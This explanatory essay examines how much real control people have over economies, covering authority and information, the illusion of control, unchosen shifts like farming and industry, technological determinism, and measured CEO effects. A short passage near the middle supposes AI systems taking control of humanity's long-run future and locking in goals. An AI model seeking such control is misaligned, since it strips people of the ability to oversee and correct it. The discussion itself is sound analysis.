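# Human control of a computerised economy: how much is real and how much is only felt

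## Formal authority, effective control and the feeling of control

Human control of an economy is the ability of the people who hold its offices, own its firms and sign its orders to change what happens in it. The word "control" covers three things here. Formal authority is the recognised right, through law, ownership or job title, to make a decision. Effective control is the power to change the outcome by deciding differently. The feeling of control is a person's or a society's belief, correct or not, that its decisions settle the outcome. The three usually occur together, so everyday speech rarely separates them, but they can occur separately, and software makes this easier.

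A wholesaler might use software to propose each week's orders to suppliers, with a manager approving them. She looks over some or all of the list before she approves it, and in a year she has not changed a line. No order can go out without her signature, so she has full formal authority. But the warehouse would hold the same goods if someone else had approved the same lists, so it is unclear in what sense she decides.

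### Who decides when one side knows more

Economists' standard model of this situation predates the software by decades. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their examples, which were human hierarchies, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve the divisions' proposals without examining them.

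In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. They have at least three projects to choose from, which they can't tell apart at first. Each would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. At least one would be bad enough for each of them that neither wants to choose at random. If they carry out no project, both get zero.

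Both then investigate. The superior has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate has probability e of learning the same. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more than the last. A superior who knows the options picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate wants. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

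Suppose the superior is busy and the subordinate diligent, with E = 0.1 and e = 0.9:

| Superior knows the options | Subordinate knows the options | Share of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9% | Superior's favourite |
| Yes | No | 1% | Superior's favourite |
| No | Yes | 81% | Subordinate's favourite, approved unexamined |
| No | No | 9% | No project |

She has formal authority in every case. She makes an informed decision in 10%, approves without examining the case in 81%, and in the other 9% nothing happens.

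A superior who lacks information approves the subordinate's proposal because that is her best option, not because she is lazy. If B is the profit from her favourite project and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the degree to which their interests coincide, the subordinate's favourite brings her αB on average. That is better than refusing, which brings her zero, and better than choosing at random, which risks the disastrous project. Her veto would still stop the proposal, but using it blindly would cost her αB on average, so she can change the outcome only by making it worse in her own estimation.

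Even the 10% overstates her control. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both people prefer the same project. If α is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, she overrules him in a fifth of the cases where both are informed. Those cases make up 9% of the total, so she overrules him in 1.8% of all cases. In another 1%, she alone is informed and starts a project that he would not have proposed. Her knowledge therefore changes the outcome in 2.8% of all cases, relative to a superior who approves everything.

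However, a low rate of overruling is weak evidence of lost control. If α were 1, a perfectly informed superior would never overrule anyone and would always get exactly what she wanted. An approval rate near 100% is therefore as consistent with this case as with an absent superior. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what the superior would have done with full information, which the approval log does not contain.

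The model also explains why checking declines. The superior chooses E so that the marginal cost of her effort equals (1 − αe)B, the gain from knowing the options herself. That gain is B with no subordinate at work, and falls to 0.28B when α = 0.8 and e = 0.9. A rational superior therefore has good reason to stop checking when her subordinate is reliable and well-disposed. Overload also reduces checking, by raising its marginal cost, and so does urgency. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved, by which time they usually have to accept it.

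"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" also identifies a benefit in the superior's loss of control. The subordinate sets his effort where its marginal cost equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that the superior is informed about the projects and b is his private benefit from his favourite one, so he works harder when she interferes less. A firm may therefore rationally give up some control to get more initiative. This argument applies poorly to software, since a purchasing program searches just as thoroughly when a manager keeps overruling it. The model's account of how information gives a subordinate real control applies almost unchanged, both to the wholesaler's manager and to a programmer approving the next step of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction).

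An ignorant superior can make some use of her authority in one way, by demanding evidence. If some of the projects her subordinate might propose would lose her money, and he can show her verifiable facts about them, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the losing ones. She still does not choose among the rest, but she has more effective control than a manager who just signs, even if both end up approving every proposal.

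### Delegating a decision and losing it

People can delegate decisions without losing control. They routinely hand decisions to employees, pilots and thermostats, and for the most part they still get what they wanted.

In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior evaluates the result afterwards and can stop the operation at a cost. Suppose that reversing a project costs 40, and that the wrong project loses the superior either 10 or 100, depending on circumstances. She steps in if she finds that she is losing 100, but not if she is losing 10. She has given up control of small errors but kept control of large ones, which is a sensible trade for most purposes. Impeachment of a president and hostile takeover of a badly run company both work this way.

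Two conditions have to hold. She must find out what the subordinate did while there is still time to act, and taking the decision back must do less harm than letting it stand. Either condition can fail without the other. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice sees everything the enchanted broom does as it floods the house, but he cannot stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the poem as a warning about automatic machines, and *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells it. The wholesaler's manager has the reverse problem, because she could switch the software off this afternoon but has no idea whether she should.

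Withdrawing from an automated system can also become harder without anyone deciding that it should. If the wholesaler dismisses the staff who used to prepare orders by hand, it can still switch the system off, but doing so will disrupt its business more than before. A formal right to take a decision back from a computer is therefore poor evidence that anyone could use that right in practice.

### Why people feel in control

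The manager may well believe that she runs the purchasing. Psychologists have studied such beliefs for half a century, mostly with games of chance, where players are known to have no control over the outcome.

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, named the phenomenon and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer proposed that people become overconfident in a game of pure luck when it has features of skilled activity, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best-known experiment in detail. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and another 26 received a card matched to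 one that somebody in the first group had picked. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. The people who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

In a further experiment, Langer varied how involved participants were with their lottery tickets. Some learned their three numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone the chance to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with plainly better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

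These prices are an indirect measure of belief. Someone may ask $8.67 because they like the player on the card or dread selling a ticket that goes on to win, without thinking that the ticket is luckier. Attempts to repeat the finding also went badly from early on. According to the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and three colleagues tried to reproduce Langer's results in four experiments in 1995 and failed each time. In *Click’n’Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) let some participants take charge of how a gamble resolved and found no sign of the illusion in the risks they took.

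The largest challenge came from Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, some participants chose their lottery numbers or colours, while a computer assigned them for the others. Those who chose did not rate their chances higher, and they did not bet more in the experiments that involved betting. To check that their measures could detect an effect, the researchers ran a version in which some numbers were more likely to win. In that version, people who could choose bet an average of 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who could not. When all numbers had the same odds, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

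One design did produce a difference between choosers and non-choosers. Participants estimated the probability that each of several identical boxes was the one holding a dollar. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 36% chance on average and non-choosers gave theirs 32%. Klusowski and colleagues traced the difference to a minority who thought from the start that one box was luckier. These people took the lucky box when they could choose and usually ended up with another when they couldn't, so choosing only let them act on a belief they already held. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the three-box test with 3,064 people. Uneven estimates came from 22.0% of those who had just chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had just received one and 20.7% of those who had done neither yet. Scores on a superstition questionnaire predicted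 uneven estimates well, but whether people had chosen their box did not.

Clark and Wohl accept much of this but ask whether it attacks a straw man. Real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think of those numbers as special, and Langer had never claimed that choice worked alone. Some related effects have replicated better. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a register of replications, records a successful repeat of another of Langer's 1975 experiments, a coin-tossing study with Jane Roth. People who guess right early in the sequence come to think they are good at guessing. The effect was smaller than expected in the repeat.

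Handing people a button is probably not enough to make them feel powerful, contrary to the popular version of the finding. A run of early successes seems a more likely cause, and managers and investors often have one. Clicking "approve" therefore doesn't show that the wholesaler's manager is deluded, since she might know perfectly well that the software does the buying.

Most of these experiments used strangers and trivial sums. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, tested 107 traders in four financial organisations. Mark Gilbert described the test in a Bloomberg column that De Palma (2007) reposted in *Illusion of Control*. A line moved up or down on a screen every half-second for 50 seconds. The experimenters told the traders that three keys might affect the line, although the keys had no effect, and then asked how much influence their typing had had. Some traders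 realised that it had none, while others were sure that they had steered the line. Those with the stronger illusion earned less and got lower ratings from their managers. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that the illusion made anyone trade badly. It does show that professional traders vary a great deal in how much control they imagine, and that those who imagined the most were still working as traders.

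People may also underestimate how much control they have. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, reported this among people who have a great deal of control. The result needs independent confirmation, because doubts about Gino's data in other papers have led the Many Co-Authors project to ask, on its page for this paper, who collected the data.

### Order without a director

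The manager at least has a superior and a set of instructions. An economy as a whole has neither, and this was true long before computers. Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher, wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". People each act for their own reasons, and together they produce a pattern that none of them planned.

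The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices can produce such a pattern in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price of tin rises. Manufacturers who can manage with less do so, others switch to substitutes, and the prices of the substitutes rise too. Thousands of people end up economising on tin, and hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek was arguing against central planning, on the grounds that the relevant facts, such as which workshop could switch to another metal next week, are scattered among people who could never report them all to one office in time.

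A tin buyer in this story has both formal authority and effective control over her own purchases, but she has almost no control over the price of tin. Nobody took that control from her, because nobody had it in a market with many buyers. "Nobody controls the economy" therefore describes a price system working normally, and is not alarming by itself.

It does not guarantee good results either. Hayek's argument is about the use of scattered knowledge, and most of the people in a pattern that uses knowledge well might still vote against it. Governments can also influence the whole without directing it. A tax on tin will reduce its use, though the tax authority cannot predict which workshops will give it up. Competition also puts pressure on those who ignore the system. A manufacturer who keeps using expensive tin after rivals have switched loses customers to them. The manufacturer keeps every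 right to decide, but can lose business by using it.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Cases as far apart as early farming and automated trading become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. Who held formal authority? Statutes, contracts and job titles usually settle this. Sometimes the answer is that nobody did, because no office existed with the right to decide the matter.
2. How often did their choice change the outcome? The rate at which people override a system is a start. It needs a comparison with what would have happened had they approved everything, and some idea of how often they would have disagreed had they known more.
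3. What would deciding otherwise have cost? A refusal may cost a few minutes, or it may cost the firm. If the holder of a right could use it only by going bankrupt, the right gives little effective control, however clear the law is.
4. What did they believe about their own control? What people said or did at the time is better evidence than what they remembered later, when success tempts them to claim the decision and failure to disown it.

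## Farming and industry: economic changes that nobody chose

Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Most of their descendants became farmers, and many of those farmers came to live under states, with slavery, epidemics and strict hierarchies. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that nobody decided on any of this. Nobody chose the industrial world in a meaningful sense either, and few of the people who lived through its arrival understood what was happening. Garfinkel concludes that no generation gets to choose the future as long as societies compete strongly with one another or drift at random. On that view, people who fear that humanity will lose control of its future to machines are wrong to assume that it has ever had that control.

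When farming spread, whole ways of life disappeared. This goes further than nobody controlling the price of tin, because a tin buyer can keep her own way of life whatever the price does.

### How farming replaced foraging

According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming began independently at least six to ten times after the last ice age. No single inventor can have mattered much, and a group that banned planting in its own valley would not have stopped farming elsewhere.

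The reason people took up farming is less obvious, since early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did. One explanation is population density. When people are few, foraging yields more food for the effort. As their numbers rise, each extra forager finds less, whereas a farmer with spare land can clear another plot and get roughly the same return. Above a certain density, a little planting is worth the trouble. The switch was reversible, and some groups went back to foraging, so a household may have had a good deal of effective control over whether to plant in a given year.

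Cereals and a settled life allowed women to have more children. According to *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, populations first grew by 1% to 2% a year, and then deaths, especially of infants, caught up with births and growth stopped. At 1% a year, a population grows by 28% in a generation of 25 years and twentyfold in about 300 years. Nobody had to intend this growth. After it, foraging on the same land could not have fed everyone, so a village could have returned to foraging only by losing most of its people.

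Living societies show a similar difference in births. Among the Agta of the Philippines in 2014, settled mothers, who farmed more, had a fertility rate of 7.7 children, compared with 6.6 for mobile mothers, who foraged more, according to *Demography of grandmothering*. The Agta also trade and work for wages, so they are an imperfect guide to the Stone Age, but *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures*, which compares several cultures, also links farming to larger families.

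As farming populations grew, they put more pressure on neighbouring foragers. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) asked whether Europe's foragers learned to farm or gave way to farmers who moved in. They built a simulation in which people move around, have children, compete for food and die, and foragers can learn farming from farmers nearby. They then compared the results with archaeological dates and with DNA from 618 Neolithic Europeans. Farming advanced by about one kilometre a year, which is consistent with many different rates of learning. But the skeletons contain so much farmer ancestry that fewer than one farmer in a thousand can have converted a forager in any year, and the two groups can rarely have had children together.

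Farmers, then, outnumbered and replaced most European foragers, who did not choose to adopt farming themselves. Something comparable happened in parts of Asia. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* reports that 27 of 34 hunter-gatherer groups there shrank after farming reached their region, based on a genetic estimate of the breeding population. In the Baltic, however, *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes a gradual change with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, which suggests that local foragers took up farming themselves.

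### Would anyone have chosen it?

Most of the evidence that farming made people worse off comes from skeletons. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were on average 3.8 cm shorter than people from before farming, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. When the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

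Other evidence supports this, with exceptions. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to famine, a narrower diet and the infections of settled life. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) found that growth in Central and Southeast Europe was stunted, then gradually recovered over 6,000 years. But *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many regions people were getting smaller before they farmed, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* points to regions where farmers and foragers differed little in size or disease. Early farmers were probably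 somewhat less healthy than foragers on average, but how much less depended heavily on the place.

None of this shows what foragers would have decided if asked. They left no record of their wishes, and they might have accepted being shorter in return for stored grain and more children. There is therefore much better evidence that nobody chose farming for humanity than that most people would have refused it.

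The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. No council or king could have decided for all of humanity, so nobody had formal authority over the change.

### Industry and the rule of products

Industrialisation came to societies with laws, parliaments and newspapers, where people had better means of objecting, but Karl Marx described a loss of control there too. In *Capital* (1867), he gave the example of English hand-loom weavers after the power loom arrived. Although they worked exactly as before, their cloth lost half its value because the power loom had roughly halved the labour needed to make cloth. A weaver still owned his loom and decided how to use it, but the value of his work depended on the decisions of people he had never met.

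Marx thought this was typical of people who produce for a market. In his view, the value of their goods changes regardless of what they want or foresee, so in effect the products rule the producers. He thought it could end once people owned production in common and ran it by a plan. The history of farming makes that remedy look incomplete. Early farmers displaced foragers without anything like a capitalist market, and a country that plans its economy can still be threatened by its neighbours' armies. By Assadi's figures, industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and it turned Britain from a marginal military power into a leading one. Other governments could still choose to stay agricultural, but their countries would then grow weaker relative to those that industrialised.

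The economist Robin Hanson (2012) made a similar point about families in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Humanity's power over the world has grown throughout history, and this growth has sped up. Values have also changed, and they changed faster when power grew faster. Lifetimes have not shortened, so people now live alongside descendants who are more powerful than they are and want different things. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with what Hanson calls modest success.

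Hanson's point that parents have little control over their grandchildren holds even though human generations share most of their values. Those shared values do give us a good reason to fear machines more than grandchildren. Children may drop their parents' religion, but they seldom want to destroy their parents, and a machine could differ from us far more than any child does.

### What it would take to choose

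Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A future shaped by competition can still be chosen, since a society may set up elections or markets deliberately for what they produce. A compromise that leaves every party a little unhappy also counts as a choice.

Assadi sees three possible escapes. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Without one, countries could coordinate closely enough to restrain each other, as they did to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer. On a smaller scale, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them and policed the system themselves. Even if countries cannot coordinate, a community might be able to ignore its rivals if defence were much easier than attack. The sea protected hunter-gatherers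 on the Andaman Islands until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. It also helped Japan's rulers keep most foreigners out for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

If competition always prevails when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

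Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these at 80%, 70% and 80%. Their product is about 45%. Assadi concludes that a person can dismiss the possibility only if they are very confident that at least one of the escapes will exist. They can be that confident without being sure of any single escape. Giving each one a 64% chance, even if the ones before it fail, brings the product just below 5%. The formula also rests on the assumption that unrestrained competition would lead somewhere almost nobody wants, which is the hardest part to establish.

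Rich countries have recently done many things that put them at a disadvantage without being conquered for it, which may seem to count against Assadi. Assadi replies that this freedom may not last. Modern people live far above subsistence, but that surplus could disappear if growth reaches a limit while populations keep rising. Technology has also changed so quickly that competition has had little time to weed out the less efficient ways of using it. Both arguments are speculative, but they explain how people could have real choices today and later lose them.

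### Is the future already written?

Garfinkel allows that history might have gone differently. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, see little room for that. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

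Different people sometimes make the same invention independently and almost simultaneously. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. If Bell had taken up another trade, the world would have had telephones at about the same time.

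This is good evidence that individual inventors have little effective control over whether a technology appears. It is weaker evidence about whole societies. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, and both were trying to improve the telegraph. Two people who respond to the same demand often find the same answer, and a society that wanted something else might have set them both to work on that. The examples also come from a biased sample, because a device that nobody invented leaves no trace. Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individuals, raises some awkward cases in *Technocalvinism*. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again for well over a thousand years. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for even longer.

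Barnett and colleagues extend the argument from inventors to societies by comparing the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years when the two peoples met in 1519. Both had irrigation, currency, cities laid out on a grid, monumental buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem, and that certain social structures must emerge at a given stage.

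Drago's best reply concerns the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even on the Maya's wide paved roads. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago points out that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them to carts. So a useful technology can remain unused for centuries among people who know how it works. The repeated invention of farming is much better evidence for convergence than the comparison with Spain, but it concerns one very broad technology over thousands of years.

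Convergence on institutions is harder still to show. The Aztec and Spanish empires both had kings and tax collectors, but both were large farming states, and many peoples in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed a state of their own. Among those that did, large differences have lasted. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. That difference alone matters a great deal if one counts the effects on animals. Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years.

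Technology pushes institutions in certain directions. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, notes that rice paddies require shared irrigation, whereas families can grow wheat on their own, and that ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, which favours male dominance. Garfinkel accepts that cultures vary by chance and that the variation can last, but guesses that the average society would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000 if its technology had stood still. Nobody has measured this. Even if the guess is right, it leaves a lot for other causes to explain, but nobody chose an institution that persists by accident. Lasting variation such as India's vegetarianism is therefore evidence against the claim that the future is fixed, but hardly against the claim that nobody controls it.

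### Cloning, nuclear power and the exceptions

Governments around the world have stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Both cases seem to count against Mechanize's argument. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century failed because people smuggled the designs abroad. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s also failed.

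Each answer is reasonable. Together they narrow the claim from all technology to technologies that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute, which people supposedly cannot give up permanently. Drago objects that this cannot be tested, because one can always say afterwards that an abandoned technology must have offered too little advantage. That is a bit too strong, since someone could first rank technologies by their expected advantage and then see which ones people gave up. Barnett and colleagues have not done this. Nuclear weapons would be a mixed result in such a test, since most states that could build them have not, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak.

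People can also create a substitute where none exists, as they did in energy. Drago describes how governments subsidised renewable power while it was still too expensive to compete, and how the cost of solar panels fell as manufacturers made more of them. The availability of a substitute was therefore partly the result of earlier decisions, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat it as a given that determines what people can refuse. Drago hopes to repeat the process with AI that assists workers, so that firms have a competitive alternative to replacing them, but admits it is unknown whether such tools could keep up with full automation.

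### Does delay count as control?

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, but they don't count this as control. Prehistoric Denmark is a useful test case. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports that hunter-gatherers there remained a continuous population for about 4,500 years. They lived largely on seafood, and imported axes suggest that they traded with farmers to the south. Farming reached them more than a thousand years later than it reached Central Europe. About 5,900 years ago, incoming farmers quickly replaced the hunter-gatherers, who contributed little to the ancestry of later people there. Another group replaced those farmers about a thousand years later.

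The delay of a thousand years lasted about 40 generations. A Dane born in the middle of it could live and die as a forager, so for her the delay was as good as permanent. But it gave her no say over what eventually happened to her people. It is also unclear whether anyone had decided to resist farming. Fishing may have been so good that farming had little appeal, in which case the Danes were lucky rather than in control.

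When people delay a change or alter how it happens, the effects can be enormous even if the eventual outcome is the same. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of Britain, which was probably too small to hold its colonies forever. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, the Baltic and Denmark both ended up with farms, but the foragers' descendants got to run them in only one of the two regions.

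Mechanize's own essay assumes that the timing of automation matters. Barnett and colleagues want to speed it up because it could bring medical cures to people alive today, and they end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. If speeding up automation by a few years is worth devoting a career to, then a delay of a few years is also a real effect, good or bad.

### Small groups and large ones

Some critics of determinism argue that a few moments and a few people decide the course of history. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He was right, and a different decision might have contributed to a nuclear war. Garfinkel also grants that some small groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

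Petrov had effective control in the plainest sense, because the outcome may have depended on his decision. But he could only prevent a disaster, not choose what came afterwards. The early Christians changed the world for two thousand years, but they could not foresee the papacy or the Crusades. If small causes can have such large effects, the future is not fixed, and Mechanize's stream is a poor comparison. But the future is also harder to foresee, and therefore harder to choose. The argument therefore weakens the claim that everything is already fixed much more than it weakens Garfinkel's.

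Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, has an objection that applies to both. Determinists treat humanity's ability to act together as constant, but it has grown, and a civilisation that could act deliberately as a whole could also decide which technologies to pursue. Assadi describes the same trend, from bands of foragers to cities, empires and a connected world economy. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and the trend may be too slow to matter. If full coordination is centuries away and the largest effects of AI are decades away, humanity will be able to make such decisions only after those effects have occurred.

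### Losing control that nobody had

Garfinkel does not think his argument shows that AI is safe. He separates two meanings of "control of our future": influence over the distant future and control over one's own life. He suggests that the people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world, may have no less influence over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did 20,000 years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. A forager could decide where to camp, whom to live with and when to leave. People can lose this everyday control even if nobody has ever had influence over the distant future, and they would probably notice its loss sooner.

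Never having had control is different from losing the chance to gain it. Several people replied to Garfinkel that humanity might one day control its long-run future, and that badly designed AI could end this possibility for good. Some go further and expect AI to take control in any case, which would make shaping the handover humanity's first and last opportunity to choose. Assadi explains why such control might be possible. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system need not age, can copy its goals without error, and could go back to an earlier version if its goals drifted. A group that gave such systems its own goals and put them in charge of enforcing the law might settle the future for a very long time.

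Garfinkel notes that missing that chance would be a loss only if the people who took it chose something better than what would have happened anyway. Hanson calls the attempt "value totalitarianism". He doubts that it is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would need. It would also give one generation control over the long run by denying that control to every later generation.

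## Company heads: how much of a firm's results they control

Someone appears to control each large company, even if nobody controls the economy over the centuries. Shareholders own the company, and a chief executive approves its factories, products and takeovers. During the twentieth century, scholars came to doubt that shareholders were in control, and later that chief executives were.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that many large American companies had so many shareholders that none held enough to direct the managers. By their count, managers with little stake of their own controlled 44% of the 200 largest non-financial companies. Small shareholders could still vote for directors, but usually just signed a form letting management vote on their behalf. Not everyone accepted that owners had lost control.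 In *The Effects of Corporate Control on Profit Rates & Dividend Payout Ratios*, Niemonen (1982) was still trying to identify the owners behind the 200 largest industrial firms.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought control had moved further down. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that a decision such as launching a new car depends on engineers, market researchers, lawyers and accountants, each of whom knows only part of what matters. He called these specialists the technostructure. By the time their proposal reaches the head of the firm, they have settled most of it in committees, and he can do little but ratify it. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, he could refuse but has no good grounds for doing so.

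Nobody has tested Galbraith's claim directly. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 American chief executives with 11,501 other top managers over the period 2004 to 2017. The other managers had an important effect on their firms' performance, but the chief executives had a larger one. This is some evidence against Galbraith's claim, though most of the specialists he described worked well below the top team.

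### Splitting up the variation in profits

Researchers cannot observe how a company would have done under a different head, so they look at whether its profitability changes when its head does. They usually measure profitability by return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the firm owns. Much of the variation in this figure has nothing to do with the head. Recessions hurt nearly everyone, some industries are more profitable than others, and some firms stay highly profitable for decades.

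To estimate how much company heads affect results, researchers first account for other influences, one at a time. They calculate how much of the variance in firms' results (the average squared distance from the mean) the calendar year explains, then how much the industry adds, then the firm's own long-run average. Last, they add the average result during each head's tenure, and the extra variance this explains is the "CEO effect". If a firm usually earns 6% but averaged 8% under one head and 4% under the next, those two-point gaps count towards the effect, but ups and downs within a tenure do not.

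Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor introduced the method in 1972 with a study of 167 American firms between 1946 and 1965. They found that heads accounted for 14.5% of the variance in profit as a share of sales, compared with about 29% for industry and 23% for the firm. Many scholars took this as proof that leaders hardly matter, but Thomas (1988) argued from the same figures that they do. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists the 1972 result alongside later American estimates, which ranged from 8.7% to 31.6%, with most between 10% and 20%. The effect also depends on the business. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger one in soap and toiletries than in shipbuilding.

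The estimated effect of a company head also depends on the comparison used. Louis Gerstner is widely credited with saving IBM, but the standard method makes him look like a poor chief executive because it compares him with IBM's average over the whole period, including his own years, and ignores the state of the firm when he arrived. Hambrick and Quigley compared heads with the condition of the firm they took over and with its rivals at the time, and found a much larger effect. FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* records a successful replication from 2022 on a much larger sample. Even with a better baseline, it isn't possible to separate a head's skill from luck.

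### What luck alone would produce

A computer could simulate 200 firms over 20 years, each with a new head every five years, for a total of 4,000 yearly results and 800 heads. If it drew every result at random, no head would have any influence.

The heads will still have different records, because five random results rarely cancel out exactly. The average of five independent results has one fifth of the variance of a single result, so the 800 tenure averages "explain" about 20% of the variation in profits even though the heads had no effect on profits.

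Removing each firm's average first takes away part of this. An average over 20 random years has one twentieth of the variance of a single year, so 5% of the variation goes to the firms, leaving 15% for the heads. In general:

share due to chance ≈ (number of heads − number of firms) ÷ number of yearly results

Here that is (800 − 200) ÷ 4,000 = 15%. The share is larger for shorter tenures because luck has less time to even out.

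In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) tested how much of the apparent effect of company heads could be due to chance, using data on about 1,400 American firms from 1993 to 2012. Heads accounted for 17.7% of the variance in return on assets. Fitza then replaced the profits with random numbers, kept everything else the same, and repeated the analysis 100 times. Heads still accounted for 13.3% on average. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance could clearly be attributed to heads rather than chance.

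Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilding the data with 3,627 heads, 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly results. The formula above predicts a chance share of 10.9%, and their random runs averaged 11.0%. Fitza's figure was higher mainly because that sample included heads who served only one year, whose "average" is a single year's result.

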